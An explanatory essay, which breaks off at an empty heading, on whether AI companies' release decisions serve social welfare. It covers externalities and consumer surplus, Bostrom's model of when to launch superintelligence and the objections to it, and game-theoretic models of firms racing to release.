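# Whether decisions to develop and release advanced AI serve the collective good

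## What it means for an AI decision to serve the collective good

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from industry rather than universities or governments. The companies choose when to train a more powerful system, when to release it and to whom. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). Their choices also affect people who have never used a chatbot, such as a household near a data centre or an illustrator whose drawings were used as training data.

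Hardly any of these people have a say in the choices. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025). In *Our principles*, his counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman, called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, rather than the laboratories alone (Altman, 2026). Both men still make these decisions, so it matters whether a choice that is good for the firm is also good for everyone else and, where it isn't, whether the firm errs by moving too fast or too slowly.

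### Five different decisions

Public argument tends to lump several decisions together as "release", though they put different people at risk.

The first outsiders feel the effects before anyone can use the model, because training takes a great deal of computing and computing takes electricity. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres, according to Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. (Data centres also run finished models, so training accounts for only some of that.)

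A company can use a model for its own coding and research without releasing it to anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. An accident with such a system could hurt people outside the company who had not benefited from it.

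Most people use AI through a hosted service. The model stays on the company's computers, users reach it over the internet, and the company can filter requests or close accounts. The company can also release a model in stages, by size, user group or date. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download the model, run it and change it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

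A company can withdraw a hosted model, but people who have built their work around it then lose access. People who would have used a finished model also lose out, usually without being told, when a company holds it back.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Social welfare is the total of benefits and harms to everyone affected, including people who are neither owners nor users. A firm's profits leave out two parts of that total. The first is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. The second is externalities, which are benefits or harms that fall on others and do not enter the decision-maker's accounts. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed such effects in 1920, as Faivre and Cen recount, with factory smoke as a harmful example and the spread of knowledge as a beneficial one.

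Write π for the firm's profit from a release, S for the users' surplus and E for the net effect on third parties, negative if they lose. Then social welfare changes by

W = π + S + E.

A firm that considers only its profit, π, releases an AI system when π is above zero, but society gains from the release only when the net social benefit, W, is above zero. When π and W have opposite signs, the firm either releases a system that harms society or withholds one that would benefit it.

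Suppose a release earns the firm 10, gives users a surplus of 30 and causes an expected harm of 50 to third parties. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-twenty chance of a harm of 1,000 counts as 50. The firm considers only its own gain of 10 and goes ahead, which doesn't require anyone there to be malicious or mistaken. Society as a whole loses 10 (10 + 30 − 50).

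Suppose a release would lose the firm 5, give users 30 and harm no one. Society would be 25 better off, but the firm would not make it because it would take a loss. The same gap between the firm's gain and society's can therefore make a developer too slow to release AI as well as too fast.

One remedy is to charge the firm for the harm, through a tax or a court. This works in the first case, where the firm would lose 40 by releasing the model and so rightly holds it back. But if the harm is 35 instead of 50, the release is worth 5 to society, while the firm would pay 35, collect only 10 and lose 25. It will hold the model back unless it can raise its prices enough to recover most of what users gain. A charge that prevents hasty releases can therefore also prevent worthwhile ones when the firm keeps only a small share of the value it creates.

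Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, offered samples of American adults money to give up AI chatbots for a month and recorded how much they would accept. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that this amount measures consumer surplus directly, because people who give up a product also stop paying for it and account for that saving when they name a price. The mean rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. *What is Generative AI Worth?* multiplies each mean by the number of users and by twelve months, which gives annual totals of $116 billion and $172 billion. For 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with about $7 billion in company revenue and concluded that about 93 percent of the American gains went to consumers.

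Taken at face value, this is a serious argument for moving faster, because firms that collect a fourteenth of what their users gain have weak reasons to build everything users would want. But the median user's price was only $11.40 in 2026, so a minority with very high valuations supplies most of the total. In Collis's figures, only 55.9 percent of adopters would turn down $1 to keep the tools for the month. The survey also asked about losing all AI tools at once, whereas a company's next release adds only the difference between the new model and the ones people already have. That difference may be small if a rival's product is nearly as good.

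Another difficulty is that some of the surplus may come from keeping up with other users. *Cognitive Debt (2026)*, a theoretical model of people handing their thinking to AI, includes this kind of arms race. In the model, everyone would prefer less AI use overall, but anyone who cuts back alone falls behind the benchmark the others set. A person in that position would demand a high price to give up a chatbot, even though they would be better off if everyone gave it up.

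### Harms that never reach the firm's accounts

Bengio and colleagues describe a market failure. Private companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that someone uses to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product does not include. This harm is left out because the victim is not a party to the sale, even though it is immediate and falls on one identifiable person.

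Diffuse harms go unchallenged because each loss is too small to fight over. Few households will hire a lawyer over $27, even if the total across a state is large. Delayed harms appear years after the revenue. *Cognitive Debt* gives the example of a decline in society's shared ability to check what AI produces. People who let AI do their thinking may weigh the loss of their own skill, but they do not weigh the loss to everyone else, who relied on a population able to spot errors and teach the next generation. The paper derives this possibility from assumptions and does not measure a decline, but if one were happening, it would be very hard to see in any company's books.

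Faivre and Cen compare tracing electricity with tracing creative work. A meter records the electricity, but no instrument records how much of an artist's work a model draws on, or how much income that artist, one of thousands affected, then loses. Courts face a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies, but responsibility is spread across the developer, the application builder, the business that deploys the system and the user, and the public lacks full information about how the developer managed the risk.

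Regulators can make companies bear some of the costs they create. Ohio's utilities commission now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This reduces the risk that other customers pay for unused grid capacity, but the approach only works where usage can be metered and charged under a contract.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence (2026)* puts the gap into a formula for firms that deploy AI. Let p be the probability of a security breach, L the loss that the firm counts, and e the extra harm to outsiders as a multiple of L. The firm plans for an expected loss of p × L, while the expected loss to society is (1 + e) × p × L. With a 2 percent chance of a breach, a loss of $10 million and e at 1.5, these come to $200,000 and $500,000. In the model, the socially best amount of deployment is never more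 than the firm would choose. This follows from the assumption that a breach can only hurt outsiders, so e is never negative. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline (2026)* reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Each firm ignores its own small effect on wages and on the risk that all firms share, so under the model's conditions human welfare would rise if every firm cut its AI capacity slightly at the same time.

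None of this establishes how big the gap is. Bengio and colleagues write only that market dynamics "may" create it. Benefits can also be diffuse, delayed and hard to trace. If a model helps a volunteer repair a flaw in widely used software, the people who avoid being hacked as a result will not pay the model's developer.

*Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* considers a laboratory's incentives both to withhold and to publish model weights. A laboratory that keeps a model behind a subscription protects its revenue, usage data and hold on customers, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. It may therefore restrict more than society would want, because it does not bear the loss to defenders elsewhere who could have used the model. But a laboratory may also publish too freely, to set a technical standard or make a competitor's paid product worthless, while the victims of misuse bear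 the harm. A firm's preference for openness or caution is therefore poor evidence on its own of what is good for the public.

### Total welfare, its distribution and consent

All of these sums offset one person's loss against another's gain. Suppose a release gives the firm 10 and users 30, while outsiders lose 20. Total welfare rises by 20, so the release is good by that standard. A second standard concerns distribution, meaning who ends up with the gains and whether the losers get anything back. The winners could fully compensate the outsiders and still come out ahead, but the first standard doesn't require this, and in most of the cases above there is no channel for doing it.

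Total welfare and fairness can conflict even in very simple settings. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets (2026)* simulated two parties who could use any available AI model in a market whose rules a regulator chose. Across more than 50,000 comparisons, adding a new model often left one party richer and the other poorer. The larger choice of models often improved the result when the regulator aimed at total welfare, but frequently made it worse when the regulator aimed at fairness. In one bargaining game, neither party ended up using the new model, but its availability forced the regulator to switch to different rules, which changed the outcome. These stylised games show that the conflict can arise, but provide little evidence of how often it does in real markets.

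A third standard is whether the people who bear the risk had a say. In October 2026, Altman told *Politico* that AI's benefits, and the agency it gives people, make it right to accept "some bad things happening" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He did not extend this to the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI, and he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. He may well be right about total welfare, but Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make the trade and that most people would refuse it if asked. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses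 the whole industry of deploying dangerous technology without people's consent while professing respect for democracy.

Requiring consent from everyone affected is an impossible standard. If each person had a veto, no powerful model would ever be released, and withholding a model also imposes a decision on people who weren't consulted, such as a patient who might have been treated sooner with its help. Critics like Austin want representative, transparent and accountable governance, which is a weaker and more practical standard. Austin concedes that few people have said clearly what that would look like. It also wouldn't guarantee good results by the other two standards, because voters can block a beneficial release or approve a harmful one.

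### Whose interests count

Each standard must also specify whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, while the impersonal view also includes those of possible future people.

Whether we count future generations hardly matters for a chatbot update, but it can determine whether a technology with even a small chance of ending humanity is worth launching. Suppose a system would bring existing people benefits worth 100 but carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, which would be a loss to existing people of 5,000. On the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, the expected loss is 50, so the system is worth launching. If we also count future generations, whose lives would together be worth, say, 1,000,000, the expected loss grows by 10,000 and far exceeds the benefits.

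The two views also differ on delay. On the person-affecting view, waiting does serious harm, because someone who dies next year gets nothing from a cure that arrives the year after. On the impersonal view, a few years' wait matters little if it makes the outcome safer, because most of the people who would ever benefit have not been born yet. The views differ most over superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated the best date for it chiefly from the standpoint of people now alive.

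## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and those risks add up. Surgery could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe, whereas without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

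Bostrom is replying to people who want to stop the development of advanced AI, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims would cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that people alive today might live for centuries.

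Most of the paper is about how long to wait before launching superintelligence, much as a patient might put off surgery in the hope of a better surgeon. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout. He treats the launch as a single event, though he accepts that it may be gradual. He leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launching now or never

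Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that if superintelligence abolished ageing, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life.

Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

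(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years left to live, the limit would be 77 percent.

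It is more useful to compare launching today with launching later, when the risk may be lower, than with never launching, since delay is also an option. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### When to stop waiting

In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate m0 of 1/40 a year before launch and at a rate m1 of 1/1,400 a year after a successful launch. The chance that a launch kills everyone, p, starts at p0. Safety work reduces it at a continuous rate g, so after t years it is p0 × e^(−gt).

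If the launch happens now, a person can expect (1 − p)/m1 more years. Waiting a little longer has three effects on that figure, expressed here per year of waiting:

- Safety work reduces the risk by g × p, which adds gp/m1 years.
- The person may die before a launch that would have succeeded, which costs m0(1 − p)/m1 years.
- The person lives through the wait itself, which adds one year.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the cost. Multiplying everything by m1 gives the condition gp + m1 > m0(1 − p), and rearranging it gives the stopping rule. Wait until the risk has fallen to

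p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + g).

If the starting risk is already below p*, launch at once. Otherwise the wait is ln(p0/p*)/g years.

Bostrom gets the same result in his Appendix A by a different route. He writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date,

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−gt))/m1,

and finds the date at which it peaks. His tables start from annual percentages, which he converts into continuous rates. A risk that halves every year falls at a continuous rate of 0.69, so his wait for "50 percent a year" is 3.9 years, while a continuous rate of 0.5 gives 4.8.

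| Continuous rate g | Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | none |
| 0.03 | 3% | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.08 | 8% | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 2.3 | 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The waits are longest at the table's intermediate rates of safety progress. When safety work is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. At g = 0.01, a year's delay cuts a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of 1.25 points. When safety work is fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further delay can reduce it only slightly. With no safety progress at all, p* is 97 percent, the same limit as in the choice between now and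 never.

One entry in the paper's tables doesn't fit the formula. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. (The correct answer for a starting risk of 80 percent is 14.3, so this looks like a copying error.)

Under the rule, people should launch once further waiting stops adding to life expectancy, and the risk can still be very large at that point. At g = 0.1, they would launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

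The constant death rate also exaggerates the harm of waiting. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is under 1 percent of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With g = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, replacing 2.5 percent with 0.8 percent in the rule lowers the threshold from 19 percent to about 7 percent and doubles the wait to about 20 years. This change overcorrects, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is still clearly longer than 9.5 years.

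### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several refinements to the basic model. Their effects are easiest to follow in a single case, where the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year. For this case, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years.

Some people value a year of life less the further off it is. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the recommended wait modestly, to 11.3 years, but the effect is drastic when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Without discounting, 1,400 expected years are worth 35 times an ordinary remaining life. With it, they are worth only about 33 years today, less than twice the 18 for an ordinary remaining life. With no safety progress, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97 percent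 to 44 percent.

If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. If it is ten times as good, the wait shortens to 4.1 years. But no matter how good that life would be, people still gain by improving their chance of reaching it, so in this case an immediate launch is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent. A large improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

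Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a standard utility function, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life and each extra year adds a little less than the one before. With γ = 0.26, a value he takes from studies in health economics, the wait rises back to 8.4 years, with a 21 percent risk at launch. But those studies rely on surveys about ordinary lifespans, and people may be far more cautious than γ = 0.26 implies when the possible outcomes are extinction and living for centuries.

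These averages cover people in very different positions. Under the basic rule, with g = 0.1 and a 50 percent risk, the best time to launch is within a month for someone with ten years left and after 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would make the launch date earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people have fewer years left on average.

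One could object that the young deserve priority because people who reach 70 have already had a full life. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best launch date significantly later. He replies that old age seems to offer little mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives. The argument from poverty is weaker because it works only if the new treatments reach the poor, and his paper largely sets aside who gets the benefits.

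### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds AGI, meaning AI that could do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this stage, followed by diminishing returns.

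In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. After that it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. The risk falls by 48 percent in the 16 months after AGI arrives, more than the 41 percent in the five years before.

The best pause in this scenario is under four months if the starting risk is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and four and a half years if it is 95 percent. If people could also speed up the development of AGI, the best launch date with a 20 percent starting risk would be 1.3 years from now, almost four years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

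The argument for hurrying depends on a windfall whose size Bostrom assumes rather than measures. The risk is also still high when the pause ends, at about 15 percent in the scenario that starts at 50 percent.

A fixed pause is also a crude plan if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, the decision-makers don't know the starting risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. They run a test each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, and the chance of failing the test equals the current risk. They launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in both cases,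 but only if the decision-makers are willing to act on a failed test.

The best length for the pause also depends on events outside the laboratory. If near-AGI systems spread biological weapons or provoked a war, waiting would become more dangerous and the best pause would shorten. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without AGI would lengthen it. If the death rate before launch dropped to its post-launch level, the 1.3-year pause would grow to about six years. Bostrom suggests that people who were confident of a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years might sensibly wait 50 years to launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious omission because his argument depends on how many people will die of old age.

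Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or drive research into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive when it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, so a developer that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose it. The model does not include rival developers, and competition between firms could make even a brief pause hard to carry out.

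### Growth, learning and gradual adoption

Economists have studied the timing of AI by asking what a planner who wants to maximise social welfare would do. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year, and asks how long the planner should keep it running. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

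The best time to stop using AI depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying. A planner should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10 percent more consumption is then worth no more than avoiding a 1 percent chance of extinction.

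If the value of extra consumption halves each time consumption doubles (logarithmic utility), the planner runs AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about 33 percent. If that value instead falls to a quarter with each doubling, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk is about 4 percent. Economists disagree about which assumption is more accurate, so this kind of model cannot settle the date.

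Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. A rich person may have little use for a second house but still want another decade of healthy life. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on AI's potential medical benefits than on its effect on economic output.

Neither approach allows for adopting AI a little at a time. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models gradual adoption across many sectors of the economy while society learns how dangerous the technology is. In the model, the best path starts slowly and speeds up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose from adopting it before the risks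 are clear. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt too quickly.

Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He points out that society may learn about some harms only by using the technology. People then learn nothing about those harms by waiting, and discover them sooner if they adopt the technology faster. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it when something goes wrong.

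The two models fit different decisions. Gans's reasoning applies well to a hosted chatbot, because users may discover faults that no laboratory test would find, and the company can withdraw it. His reasoning can't justify a launch that might kill everyone, since if it did, nobody would be left to learn from it. Bostrom's pause is meant to let developers study the finished system before exposing the public to it. This would work only if the laboratory could contain the system and the system's behaviour there reliably predicted its behaviour outside.

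### Counting future generations

By contrast, Bostrom's earlier *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes the impersonal view, on which even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion equally good years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. It would therefore be worth waiting up to 10 million years to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point.

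In the stopping rule, the harm of waiting depends on which of the two views one takes. On the person-affecting view, it comes from m0, the rate at which individuals die. On the impersonal view, these deaths matter little compared with humanity's whole future, so the harm comes from h, the annual chance that something other than superintelligence wipes everyone out. Bostrom mentions a model by Binder (2021) that weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. With a very long future at stake, the threshold becomes roughly h/(h + g).

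Suppose h is 0.1 percent a year and the starting risk is 50 percent. At g = 0.1, the best wait is 9.5 years under the person-affecting rule, which counts only people now alive, and about 39 years under the impersonal rule, which also counts future generations. By year 39, the risk has fallen to 1 percent. Slower safety progress shortens the first wait and lengthens the second. At g = 0.01, it is best to launch immediately under the person-affecting rule and to wait about 170 years under the impersonal rule.

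The impersonal view does not always favour delay. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the wait at g = 0.1 would shrink from 39 years to 17. Bostrom also cites Aschenbrenner (2020), who suggests that humanity is in an especially dangerous period, able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve long-run survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

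### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people want. He suggests that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but it's a reasonable guess. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit adds that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand.

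Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later date and concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had "lamely" set aside for possible future work.

That last reply is a major concession, because the wish for humanity to continue belongs to people who exist now. A person-affecting calculation that counted people's preferences would have to include that wish, even if it gave no weight to future people.

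The 97 percent figure drew a different objection. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would pass the test (3 percent of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40), though few people would call it acceptable. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that his later models allow for diminishing returns. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance.

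Bostrom is right that he never recommended launching at a 97 percent risk. But under the later models, launching is still the better choice in some cases at risks of 15 or 20 percent, which means an expected 1.2 to 1.6 billion deaths. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance does little to excuse a developer, because particular people choose to launch the system.

Haggstrom thinks the worst omission in Bostrom's analysis is consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to support building superintelligence before anyone does it. Bostrom pointed out in the discussion that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery. His analysis is meant to inform whoever makes the choice, and he doubted that the real process would be especially legitimate.

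The surgery analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient accepts a risk to his own life for his own benefit, while a launch would impose one date on 8 billion people. By Bostrom's own reckoning, the old and the young should want different dates. Knowing which date maximises average life expectancy doesn't give anyone the right to choose it for everyone else.

Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse, since he can answer anyone who calls the conclusions reckless by saying he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed and forget its restrictions, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quoted the abstract, which begins with the surgery analogy but also states the person-affecting premise.

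Another participant in the discussion objected to the premise, arguing that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The arithmetic supports this. If people in 1900 had faced a 5 percent chance of 1,400-year lives and a 95 percent chance of extinction, taking the gamble would have raised their life expectancy, but probably nobody alive today would have been born.

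The person-affecting view has serious defenders. Someone who is never born cannot be deprived of anything, so declining to create a happy person seems to wrong nobody. On the impersonal view, which counts every possible future person fully, the 8 billion people alive today count for almost nothing by comparison, and morality could require them to make enormous sacrifices for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. One commenter argued that most people don't live by the impersonal view, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend much more on amenities for the current population than on nuclear waste or climate change. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it deserved consideration alongside other views.

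This evidence shows that people care less about future generations than about themselves and their families, not that they don't care at all. Even a little concern changes when it is best to launch. In Bostrom's basic model with a starting risk of 50 percent and g = 0.1, launching after 9.5 years gives people now alive an average of 899 more years and carries a 19 percent risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up 1 percent of those years to improve humanity's chance of survival, they could wait about 12 years and launch at a risk of 15 percent. If they gave up 10 percent, they could wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 7 percent.

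## Economic models of rival firms deciding when to release

Bostrom's calculation assumes a single decision-maker, who can wait as long as is optimal. But a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. Economists use game theory to work out what each company will do when its best choice depends on what the others do.

### Two firms and an early release

Suppose two firms have each built a new AI system and can either release it now or spend a few more months on safety work. If both wait, each earns 4. If only one releases early, it takes most of the market and earns 7, while the other earns 1. If both release early, they split the market again and earn 4 each. Every early release also causes an expected harm of 10 to the public, and the law makes the firm pay some share of it. One firm's earnings are then:

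| | Pays none of the harm | Pays 20% | Pays 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It releases early, rival waits | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| It waits, rival releases early | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both release early | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At 20 percent, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. It earns 5 instead of 4 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also releases early. So both release early and earn 2 each, instead of the 4 each they could have earned by waiting, and the public bears the other 16 of the harm. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals release earlier or less safely than they would all prefer because each fears falling behind.

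In either case, a firm gains 3 by going early, before paying for any harm. If it has to pay for more than 30 percent of the harm, the payment exceeds that gain, and both firms wait. The law therefore only has to charge firms for enough of the harm to outweigh the gain from going early. If the gain were 6, they would have to pay for more than 60 percent of the harm.

Firms that pay nothing earn 4 each with or without a rule against early release, so they have no reason to want one. If they paid 20 percent, the rule would be worth 2 to each.

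The firms might also wait without a rule if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each expects that if either releases early once, both will release early from then on. At 20 percent, a firm that releases early then gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it will wait as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as this one. This threat does not deter a firm if the first release wins the market for good.

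### The original race model

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends their model. In the model, every firm is already in the race and chooses only its safety level s, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest c − s wins, where c is a firm's capability. If there is a disaster, every firm gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much a firm minds losing to a rival.

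If the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It will stay behind as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the safest the leader can be without losing its place is

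s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. At an enmity of 0.8 it is 75 percent, and at 0.2 it is zero. The danger is greatest when the race is close and the firms badly want to beat each other.

A windfall clause is a promise by firms to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. It would lower e, because losing matters less to a firm if the winner shares the profits.

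### How much of the harm one firm should pay for

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start with a firm that has no rivals. A safe system brings the firm a profit B and its users a surplus C. An unsafe one does harm D, of which the firm pays L. They find that the firm's choice of release date matches society's exactly when the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of consumer surplus to profit:

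(D − L)/L = C/B, or L = D × B/(B + C).

A firm that keeps a quarter of the benefits of a release should pay for a quarter of the harm. This rule allows worthwhile releases that full liability would prevent. Suppose a release earns the firm 10 and gives users 30. If the expected harm is 50, the firm would have to pay 12.5, which is more than it earns, so it would not release the system. If the expected harm is 35, the firm would pay 8.75 and release it, and society would gain 5.

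The right share is hard to measure. It would be near 7 percent under Collis's estimate that American users received about 93 percent of the gains from chatbots. But a new model that mostly takes customers from a competitor creates much less value for society than its owner's profit suggests, so its owner should pay a larger share.

The model also covers testing. The firm can release the system at once, learn over the first period whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. Or it can spend that period on private tests, which catch an unsafe system with some probability, and release afterwards if they find nothing. When the two periods count equally, tests that catch fewer than half of unsafe systems never change the decision, for the firm or for society, because the system is either worth releasing immediately or not worth releasing at all.

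### Too early and too late

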